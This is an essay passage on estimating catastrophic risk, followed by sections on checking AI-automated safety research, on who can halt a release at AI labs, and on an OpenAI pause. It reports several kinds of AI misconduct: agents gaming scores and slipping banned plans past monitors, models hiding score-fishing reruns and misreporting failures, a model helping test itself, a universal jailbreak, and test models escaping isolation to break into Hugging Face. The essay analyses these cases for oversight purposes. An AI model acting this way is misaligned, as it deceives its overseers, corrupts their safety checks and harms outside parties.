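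Longer arguments are more likely to contain an error. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in Dar and colleagues' argument about strangelets. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument would have a 0.3 per cent chance of being flawed. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, did a similar calculation for part of an argument that an AI system would not help cyberattackers. They needed 99.3 per cent confidence in each of that part's seven components to have 95 per cent confidence in all seven together.

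### When a second argument helps

A second argument for the same conclusion can greatly lower the overall risk estimate. Suppose the earlier report, with its one-in-a-billion estimate, has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw, and the risk is also one in a thousand if every argument fails. With one argument, the overall risk is about one in a million. If a second argument is just as reliable and fails independently, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the overall risk falls to about one in 500 million.

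Suppose all the doubt about the first argument concerns one assumption that the second argument also relies on. If that assumption is false, both arguments fail, so the overall risk stays at one in a million. If only half the doubt concerns the shared assumption, the risk falls to about one in two million, still far above one in 500 million.

Reviewers can share a blind spot in the same way. Johnson describes an LHC magnet that broke apart during a test in 2007 because its designers had overlooked "some very simple balance of forces", in the words of the director of Fermilab, the American laboratory that built it. Four engineering reviews between 1998 and 2002 had missed the mistake.

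A link between arguments can also help if the failure of one makes another more likely to apply, as in Giddings and Mangano's black hole paper, which Ord and colleagues praised for its backup arguments. Whatever kept a black hole from evaporating would probably also keep it electrically charged, and the argument that charged black holes are harmless would then apply.

Ord and colleagues still thought CERN's safety report should not settle the question. To illustrate, they set a limit of 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive, the risk of disaster from a flawed argument would then have to be below about 1 in 6.5 million. Even if the chance of a serious flaw were only 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They thought nobody had justified such a low figure.

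The chance of a dangerous black hole may plausibly be below 0.15 per cent, because it requires so many unlikely things at once, but physicists had published no estimate to support this. Johnson found that Mangano had given a figure of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk. It was the chance that a certain white dwarf would have survived if dangerous black holes were possible. The calculation depended on a model of how such stars stop black holes, and the chance that the model is wrong is far greater than 10⁻⁴⁰.

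### Judging decisions by their outcomes

Outcome bias is the habit of judging a decision by how it turned out. A good outcome should change our minds only to the extent that it was likelier under one view of the risk than under another. Before Challenger's last flight, shuttles had flown 24 times without losing a crew. The chance of 24 safe flights was 79 per cent if the risk on each was 1 in 100, as engineers thought, and 99.98 per cent if it was 1 in 100,000, as managers thought. The record therefore favoured the managers' estimate by only about 1.3 to 1.

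Longer records are also weaker evidence than they look. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025), a catalogue of flaws in safety arguments, includes the example of a drone claimed to be safe because its last 100 flights went well. A drone with a 3 per cent chance of trouble on each flight would still complete 100 flights without trouble about one time in twenty.

A bad outcome can be much stronger evidence than a good one. The engineers' estimate of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight was a thousand times the managers', so a loss strongly favored the engineers' estimate. But a loss does not prove that a decision was bad, since a careful person can accept a small risk for good reasons and be unlucky.

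### Is our survival evidence?

World-ending risks are also harder to estimate because nobody would be left to observe the disaster. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, argue that our ancestors' survival for billions of years is not evidence that such disasters are rare. However often planets are destroyed, observers will always find themselves on one that has survived so far. They suggest that a typical region of space might be sterilised every 10,000 years and that we might have been extremely lucky.

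This objection does not apply to every argument from nature. If Mars or a distant white dwarf had collapsed, we could still be here to notice, so their survival is evidence of safety. The hardest case is vacuum decay, in which empty space falls into a lower-energy state and the change spreads at the speed of light. It would destroy us without warning, so the fact that it has not reached us is little evidence of safety.

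Tegmark and Bostrom therefore used other evidence, the date of the Earth's formation. The Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which is relatively late. If disasters were frequent, few regions would last that long, and most observers would live on planets that formed earlier. Tegmark and Bostrom concluded, with 99.9 per cent confidence, that such disasters happen to a given planet less than about once in a billion years. The 1999 Brookhaven review had suggested that accelerators would trigger disasters at least a thousand times less often than nature does, so the two put the risk from accelerators below 10⁻¹² a year.

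In *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* (2005), the physicist Adrian Kent called this inference a fundamental error. If disasters destroy planets only after they form, a late planet is as likely as an early one to survive for a given time, so the Earth's age is no evidence about the risk. His objection is right for black holes and asteroids. It is weaker for vacuum decay, which would destroy a region whether or not it yet contained a planet, and which was the case where Tegmark and Bostrom most needed the argument. But Kent also noted that on the Brookhaven team's most cautious assumptions the factor of a thousand shrinks to ten. Ord and colleagues treat Tegmark and Bostrom's paper as having repaired a flaw in the case for the Brookhaven collider, which had by then been running for five years, but Kent's reply suggests that the repair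 was also flawed.

### Would taking tiny risks seriously forbid everything?

Price sums up his principle as "Big bang, low bar", meaning that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can ignore it. He was answering an editorial in *Nature* that dismissed fears of human extinction from AI. Commercial aviation has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, and he suggests that rate as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that threatens the whole species.

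One objection is that someone can make any action look unacceptable by claiming that it might end the world. In a version of this problem that philosophers call *Pascal's mugging*, a stranger demands your wallet and threatens a harm so vast that even a tiny chance of it seems to outweigh the money. Price thinks the answer must rely on the expertise of the people raising the concern. He adds that the objection doesn't apply to AI, because experts' estimates of the risk are far from tiny.

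Ord and colleagues use the example of dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that this won't destroy the world, but there is no known plausible way it could. Not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause the disaster, so the two risks cancel out. The LHC was different because physicists had described a way it might make black holes. Johnson makes the same point about a physicist who joked that the collider might produce dragons that eat us. No critic had relied on the fact that quantum theory gives almost anything some tiny chance of happening.

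This answer works well at the extremes, but experts can disagree about whether a proposed mechanism is plausible. Price's principle is easier to defend as a rule about when to investigate than as a rule about when to stop. An investigation takes limited time and money, and if it finds that the mechanism would not work, the project can go ahead. The principle would have required NASA to find out how cold seals behave before flying with them, but not to wait for certainty.

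Ord and colleagues also apply their argument to itself. If there is a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong and we should accept a report's figure of one in a billion, a 10 per cent chance that the true figure is one in a million still raises the overall estimate to about one in 10 million.

### Can a disaster be impossible?

Hans Bethe thought that igniting the atmosphere was impossible rather than improbable, which in the formula means that P(X | A) is zero. The second half of the formula still applies, because the argument for impossibility might be flawed. CERN's chief scientist said in 2007 that officials were instructed to describe the risk from the LHC as zero rather than very small. Johnson treats this as a way of avoiding an argument about how much risk is acceptable.

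Bethe had better reasons than public relations for ruling out a runaway reaction. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Bethe (1946) estimated that a bomb would heat the surrounding air or water to about a million degrees, compared with 20 million at the centre of an ordinary star. Even at 20 million degrees, he calculated, the likeliest reactions in water would release at least 10²⁶ times too little energy to sustain themselves. An error that reversed his conclusion would have to be vastly larger than the one at Castle Bravo, and in physics that experimenters had repeatedly tested at energies higher than those in the air around a bomb.

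He also argued that the elements in air and water are common in stars, which would already have used them up if they reacted readily at such temperatures. He regarded this only as supporting evidence, because astronomers' knowledge of the temperatures inside stars depended on theory.

A general error rate for scientific papers is a poor guide to the chance that Bethe was wrong, because most mistakes in his argument would have left the conclusion standing. His certainty seems to have been genuine, since he told Horgan that his only worry at Trinity was that the initiator, which he had helped design, might not work. But his public language varied. After the war, Time reported that he told a Senate committee that ignition "seems extremely unlikely". In the 1946 article, he limited his assurance to bombs that people had built or conceived on paper. He wrote that a detailed study of an improved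 bomb's features would be "absolutely essential" before anyone tested it.

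## How well can AI labs check safety research done by AI systems?

Hans Bethe could vouch for the ignition calculation because he knew the physics as well as anyone who had worked on it. AI labs are starting to receive research that none of their staff wrote and few have time to read closely. How far they can trust it depends largely on whether the task has a score that the AI system cannot influence.

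### Research with a score

In August 2026 Chen Yueh-Han and two colleagues published *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, the study in which AI agents reduced ten kinds of misbehaviour. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Four agents surveyed the literature, then five more worked in parallel on one failure, such as deception or sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). Each of the five chose a method, wrote a short paper explaining it, and used it to train a small open model for about half an hour on one GPU. A separate program scored the trained model. The agent posted the result to a forum the other four could read, then started on its next idea. A run lasted up to 48 hours.

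The program compared each trained model with the untrained one on three to five public tests:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A perfect score is 1, so a model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap. The researchers combined the test results with a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any one test shows no improvement, so an agent could not score well by excelling at one test and ignoring the rest. They also threw out any method that made the model clearly worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

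The agents made progress on all ten failures. For comparison, 28 experienced researchers, each with up to eight hours, supplied 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the humans closed 20 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*.

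The comparison favours the agents, because the humans submitted their ideas once and could not revise them after seeing a score. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 attempts, and picking the best selects for lucky scores as well as good methods. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a typical random error of two points, the highest score would be about five points too high. An error of that size could not explain the difference on deception, but it could change the result of a close comparison.

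An earlier experiment on training a strong model under a weaker one's supervision had a similar result. Anthropic reports that nine agents spent a total of 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000, and closed 97 per cent of the performance gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers.

In both experiments, an agent could try something, get a numerical result soon afterwards and try again, but many questions that matter for safety can't be studied this way.

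### Research without a score

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could help decide which research is worth doing. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for safety experiments, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, first alone and then again after discussing them in pairs. The models were tested on 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. Other researchers' scores matched that preference about 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched it 60 per cent of the time, and none of the others did clearly better than guessing. These figures are uncertain by about ten points either way. Even Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents, scored near chance.

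The human results are also discouraging. Before the discussions, and without selection for confidence, researchers agreed with one another 53 per cent of the time, which is barely better than chance. The 77 per cent figure applies only to the clearest cases. The researchers had 90 minutes to read and score 15 proposals, or six minutes each, and another hour to discuss them. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. That is probably true, but a lab with hundreds of AI-written proposals might have to review them about as quickly.

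Models are better at designing experiments than at choosing which questions to study. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. They contrast this with broader analyses that claim AI's "experimental research taste" now exceeds that of human experts.

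Running a whole research project is even harder for AI systems. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave two models 3,000 hours of GPU time each and asked them to invent a training technique. The target was a technique that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen. After an adjustment for slower training, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the published technique's improvement, and Fable 5 achieved none.

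Both models nevertheless implied that they had succeeded, although they had repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them. Owen and Bye had to check every result themselves.

A model can also mislead its readers without any sign of cheating. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on the everyday work of Epoch AI, the research group that also ran the previous experiment. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot study of other models but allowed them too little text to work with, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Someone who read only the write-up would have been misled about the models, even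 if all the arithmetic was correct.

Epoch AI repeated the exercise with newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its own index of AI capabilities.

### What each check can miss

Labs can check automated research in several ways. The times below come from the August study and *TASTE*.

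| Check | How long it took | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A test the agents never saw | Under two hours per method, including the research and training | Failures that no test covers |
| Replication from a new random start | About half an hour of training per repeat | A flaw in the test itself, which every repeat shares |
| Trying the method on a larger model | Longer, because training costs more as models grow | Behaviour that appears only in far more capable models |
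| Simulated conversations | One to five turns each | Harm that develops over days of work |
| Review by another AI model | Fast enough to cover all 1,601 methods | Mistakes that both models make |
| Human review | About ten minutes per proposal, with discussion | Anything that takes longer to notice |

The *held-out* test, which the agents never saw, is the best protection against lucky results and methods that work only on the tests they were built for. In the August study, the top method for each of the ten failures beat the untrained model on its held-out test. Diverse tests also mattered, because the gains did not generalise when agents worked towards only one benchmark.

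But a held-out test becomes less informative once people use it to make choices. Chen and colleagues used theirs to decide which of the leading methods to examine further, so they needed a separate final test. They used Petri, a tool that puts a model through simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The chosen methods beat the untrained models in almost every comparison.

In a further experiment, the closest to what a lab might do in practice, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours finding training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After training on about 2,400 examples, that version scored 65 per cent on Petri, against 72 per cent for the released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. This is impressive for so few examples. But Petri was no longer an independent test, because Sonnet 5 had been working to raise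 the Petri score.

Trying a method on a larger model tests whether it works beyond the models used to develop it. The gains held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger than the originals, but the originals had only about 2 to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the larger ones were still small by commercial standards. The team also did not test whether the gains would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

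All of these checks look for known failures. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures have no test because they are new, or because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to write one. Other failures may show up only when a model works on its own for days, and researchers would need many long runs to see them reliably. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report from the evaluation group METR, that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

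People could in principle look for what the tests leave out, but the August study produced 1,601 methods, and a researcher who spent an hour on each paper and its code would need 40 working weeks. That would cost about $240,000 at the $150 an hour the study paid its human researchers, while the agents cost about $4 an hour to run.

### Why a similar model is a weak reviewer

Having AI models do the reviewing could save that time, and Chen and colleagues did this. Before each training run, one copy of Opus 4.8 read the agent's code and looked for banned shortcuts, such as training on test data. Another monitor compared the code with the agent's paper. After the runs, a monitor searched the records of all 1,601 attempts, including the agents' written reasoning, and Opus 4.8 examined the suspicious ones in full.

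It confirmed cheating in 39 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of them, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. In ten, it had built training data that imitated the format of a test, and in eight it had tried to get a banned plan past the reviewer by disguising it. Some attempts involved more than one kind of cheating. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on a leaderboard, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked.

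The 2.4 per cent covers only the cheating that the monitors recognised. Nobody knows how much they missed, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

Reviews like these are closer to checking the steps of an analysis than to validating it. By comparing a paper with its code, a reviewer can confirm that the agent did what it described, but not that the test measures deception or that a model which deceives less on the test will deceive less in use. A reader with a different background might question those assumptions, but a model with the same training as the agent is more likely to share them.

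Adding more reviewers of the same kind helps little, just as a second safety argument helps little if it relies on the same doubtful assumption as the first. Suppose 10 per cent of papers contain a serious error, and half of those errors are ones that neither the author nor any similar reviewer can detect. Then at least 5 per cent of papers will pass review with a serious error, however many such reviewers the lab adds.

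Models have biases of this kind. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. When two proposals answered the same question, models put too much weight on how directly each one answered it, although the instructions were not to focus on this. Fable 5 was right on 69 per cent of the 74 pairs that answered different questions, but its overall score of 60 per cent implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that answered the same question.

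The wording of a request can also change an AI reviewer's verdict. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tested whether models can spot weak research proposals. The open model Llama 3.3 passed every proposal that experts considered sound and caught only 5.4 per cent of the weak ones. With a harsher prompt, it caught 55.6 per cent of the weak proposals but rejected about a quarter of the sound ones. Llama 3.3 dates from 2024, and newer models may be more discerning. Still, a lab that relied on such a reviewer could get a reassuring answer because it worded the prompt mildly.

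The problem gets worse if models learn to please AI reviewers. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, even when the user wanted something else. This is one critic's impression, but if he is right, a lab would have reason to worry about using the model to write research that another model will grade.

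AI systems with access to measurements can check more than the calculations. In his newsletter *Import AI*, Jack Clark describes a test in which an agent must work out the thermal properties of an unknown material. It gets a heat-flow simulator and can run four more experiments on the sample. Without telling the agent, the testers sometimes use a simulator that leaves out part of the physics, such as heat escaping through the sides. At their default settings, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 dealt with this reliably. This was possible because they could compare the simulator's predictions with the sample's behaviour.

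Nobody has a sample they could measure to find out whether a future model will deceive its makers. If a lab knows it hasn't found a solution, it can still decide to wait. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* describes the danger that nobody notices errors in the safety research and the lab goes ahead.

The essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* distinguishes between judging research by its output and judging it by the process that produced it. It proposes using AI agents on empirical work to test and improve both kinds of judgement. Such tests could show a lab how often its reviewers miss errors when the right answer is known, though the errors might be different when the answer is unknown.

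### Testing against a release date

Careful checking takes time, and there is some evidence that labs have cut it short. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some staff and outside testers only days to examine new models, while earlier testers had been given months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient. That may well be true of tests that produce a score, but automation does much less to speed up the search for problems nobody has thought of.

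In February 2026 Anthropic described a different shortcut in the *system card* (the document in which a lab reports its tests of a new model) for Claude Opus 4.6. Under time pressure, staff had used Opus 4.6 to debug the code that was testing it and to analyse the results. Hamming had at least checked someone else's calculation, but Opus 4.6 was helping to test itself, and Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such an opportunity to influence the tools meant to measure it.

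Outside testers sometimes run out of time to examine the final version. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested OpenAI's safeguards against the use of GPT-5.5 for cyberattacks. In six hours, its experts found a "universal jailbreak", a technique that would let users get round the safeguards generally. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that its own external testing campaigns had confirmed this. But the institute could not properly test the final version, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's claim. OpenAI may have been right, but the testers it cited were working for the company that wanted to release the model.

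OpenAI was still correcting its published results for GPT-6 Astra after the release. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) found that on launch day the model's reported rate of false statements fell from 4.2 to 2 per cent within about two hours. The previous model's figure also fell, from 12.2 to 9.4 per cent, and four other measures changed. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of the available model's performance.

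Six days later OpenAI amended the alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to clarify which tests it had built after training and to add that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". The new wording is more accurate, but people had already been using the model for six days without that warning. Neither change proves that a deadline caused a mistake.

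The record of GPT-6.2 Astra is more encouraging. SecureBio, a group that specialises in biological risks, describes its work in *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It received access on 26 October and reported its first findings four days later. It found that an early version, tested without the separate filters that block dangerous requests, rarely refused to help with evading biosecurity screening. Versions with all the production safeguards refused throughout. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every time. SecureBio received the launch candidates on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November, and the model was released on 17 November.

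So three weeks were enough for an independent group to find a weakness in one area and for OpenAI to fix it. But OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on the day of the release, so outsiders without early access could start examining its safety analysis only after the company had acted on it.

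## Who can hold a release at an AI lab?

If OpenAI had refused to fix the weakness that SecureBio found in GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio could not have delayed the release. Neither American nor European law requires a licence to release an AI model, so the power to delay a release depends mainly on each company's own safety policy, which the company can change.

### Who signs

Each company's own staff write the safety analysis under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), but the companies differ over who judges it.

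| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews the analysis | Other staff, and usually some trusted outsiders | A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff | An "appropriate governance function" |
| Decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a deputy | The same unnamed function |
| Can overrule | The board, which usually hears after the decision | The board's Safety and Security Committee | Nobody named |

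Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee, runs the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy has no rule for a disagreement between the officer and the chief executive. Once both approve a risk report, they send it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission. The trustees own no shares in Anthropic, according to Anthropic (2026). But these reports appear every three to six months, so the policy's fullest procedure seldom coincides with a release. For a release in between, Anthropic must publish a risk analysis only if the new model is significantly more capable than the models it has already assessed.

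Other Anthropic employees cannot block a release, but at least 200 of them receive the full report. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and Anthropic promises to protect them from retaliation. An employee who thinks the two signatories followed the procedure but reached the wrong answer has no formal appeal.

OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025, and in May OpenAI (2026) described it as still the foundation of its approach. It allows the chief executive to reject the advisory group's recommendation and the board committee to reverse the chief executive's decision. As a condition of accepting OpenAI's corporate restructuring in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general secured a stronger power for the committee, which can now halt a release even if the framework would allow it. On paper, this is the clearest power to delay a release at any of the three companies.

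The governance section of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is three sentences long. Google (2026) elsewhere names a Launch Review forum that approves model releases. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a broadly favourable analysis, criticises the section as thin and finds little accountability to outsiders. The framework does not identify who could refuse a release, whereas NASA's launch chain in 1986 had a known manager at each level.

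### If a rival moves first

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as the Centre for the Governance of AI recounts in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

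The current policy contains two firmer promises to delay that both depend on what competitors do. They apply to models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or that are already doubling the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong case for safety or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every rival with such a model can make a strong case for safety, Anthropic will delay until its own protections are as good as theirs. Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor is careless or secretive, which may be the most likely situation. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too.

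The policy also requires both the board and the Trust to approve the risk report if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the rewrite in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. That is true, but it is still harder for a company to publicly abandon a promise than to let one expire under its own terms.

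OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025. It may now adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protections (*OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI*, 2025). OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. The same update ended an earlier rule against releasing any model that posed more than a "medium" risk, according to Fortune (2025). Some safety experts praised the clearer risk categories. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* also found the new version better organised, but objected that it did not specify how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked.

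Google DeepMind needs no special clause about rivals' models, because it already considers them in its ordinary judgement. If another public model is similarly capable and has few protections, the company reasons that releasing its own adds little risk. This can be correct for each release taken alone. But if every company reasons this way, each release makes the next easier to justify, and nobody assesses the total risk.

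### What outside evaluators can do

Under Anthropic's terms, outside reviewers must have no financial interest in the company or close personal ties to its staff, and the Trust must approve them. Together they see the whole report, except anything Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons. They have 30 days to comment and may publish criticism, including of Anthropic's conduct, as long as they don't reveal its secrets.

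These reviewers would be independent in the sense used here. But Anthropic requires a review only when the Trust asks for one, or when a heavily redacted report covers a model that can automate AI research. The reviewers get the report within a week of the board receiving it, normally after the chief executive has approved it. Anthropic hopes to move the review earlier.

The policy also recommends very high standards of evidence once AI systems may be doing much of the research behind the risk assessment. But this is one of its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following on its own.

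Evaluators publish criticism. METR questioned the methods behind Anthropic's risk report but agreed that the risk was low (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). In October 2026 METR also published a critical review of how OpenAI monitors its internal AI agents. But even the UK AI Security Institute tests models only by agreement with the companies, and it could not insist on more time with GPT-5.5.

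Anthropic has since begun working with *embedded evaluators*, outsiders with access like an employee's. They could notice a problem months before a finished report reached an outside reader. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says he wants legislation to include them, but for now they are there because Anthropic invited them.

### What governments can do

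California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, and to tell the state about serious safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements. The bill New York's legislature first passed would also have banned companies from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated the removal of that clause. Neither law requires a company to get the state's approval before releasing a model.

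The European Union's AI Act goes further. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Since August 2026 the European Commission has also been able to ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and to fine it for refusing. But the Commission does not approve models in advance, so it would usually act after a release.

The US federal government has no equivalent statute, yet it held up models from two companies in the summer of 2026. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers because officials had judged it similar in capability to Anthropic's models. According to Nolan, the administration did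 this with few rules and little transparency. Outsiders could therefore see that the government had the power to delay a model, but not what a company had to show to satisfy it.

The official arrangements are voluntary. Under an executive order issued in June, companies may choose to give the government confidential access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, according to the Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026). In September six companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering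 making the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026).

### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI halted some of its work in July 2026. It had been testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model in an isolated environment. The models escaped, reached the internet through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. They had inferred that the company might have the test answers, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected it with the test.

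Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause model training, Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. A later Axios article, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, describes the pause as covering parts of frontier development. OpenAI also deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model, which it said it had never planned to release.

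The company itself seems to have decided on the pause, since neither Axios nor Nolan mentions an order from the board's safety committee or a government. Several outside experts thought the incident might have crossed the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's framework, at which the company has pledged to stop development until it has better controls. OpenAI had not confirmed this when Nolan wrote, so the framework may have required the pause, or Altman may have chosen it himself.

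It is also unclear what ended the pause. In the statements that Axios and Nolan quote, OpenAI gave no condition for resuming. It released GPT-6 Astra in September, though Astra may not have been one of the paused projects. Without a stated condition, outsiders cannot tell whether a company resumed because it had solved the problem or because waiting had become too expensive.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

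A week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on the day of publication, 28 July, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,224 by the time Mowshowitz wrote *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

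An early count, which Mowshowitz reprints, found 546 signatories from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google. About one in ten Anthropic employees had signed, compared with about 4 per cent of the three companies' combined staff. Mowshowitz adds that a far larger share of the best-known researchers signed, and that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was conspicuously missing.

The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing AI development, in case the world needs them, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They were concerned that AI systems may soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them.

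They also argued that no company or country can easily slow down alone, because all face intense competitive pressure. Axios compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each has a reason not to. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic had argued at greater length in June that a pause by one laboratory would only change who was in the lead. A useful pause would need leading laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions and to check that the others had stopped. Anthropic thought this checking would be harder than verifying a nuclear treaty, because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo.

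The signatories disagreed about what should follow. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wants the labs to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he thought a plan would be better than a panicked response to a crisis. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the statement understated the danger. He argued that the authorities would immediately close a bridge if engineers disagreed this much about whether it would collapse.

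In September, a few days after the release of GPT-6 Astra, Pachocki went further than the statement. He wrote in an essay called "An Alien Mind" that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He is well placed to judge, but he was describing a limit for the whole industry, and "much longer" is too vague for anyone at OpenAI to know which release to hold.

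The claim that nobody can slow down alone is more convincing for a pause of years than for one of weeks. OpenAI stopped some of its work in July and was still among the leaders in the autumn. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November Amodei announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. No rival had agreed to do the same. But pausing general release sets a company back less than pausing development, since it can go on training models and using them internally.

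### Are the companies' own processes enough?

Some people think company policies and voluntary agreements are enough, or at least better than the alternatives. They argue that companies know their models best and can change their methods quickly, whereas fixed rules can make safety work worse. Anthropic's first policy required a full assessment every three months. The company found that this made teams favour frequent tests over thorough ones, and it lengthened the interval to six months in 2024. The Internet Governance Project, a research group sceptical of calls for a pause, is more worried about the growing ties between AI developers and national security agencies.

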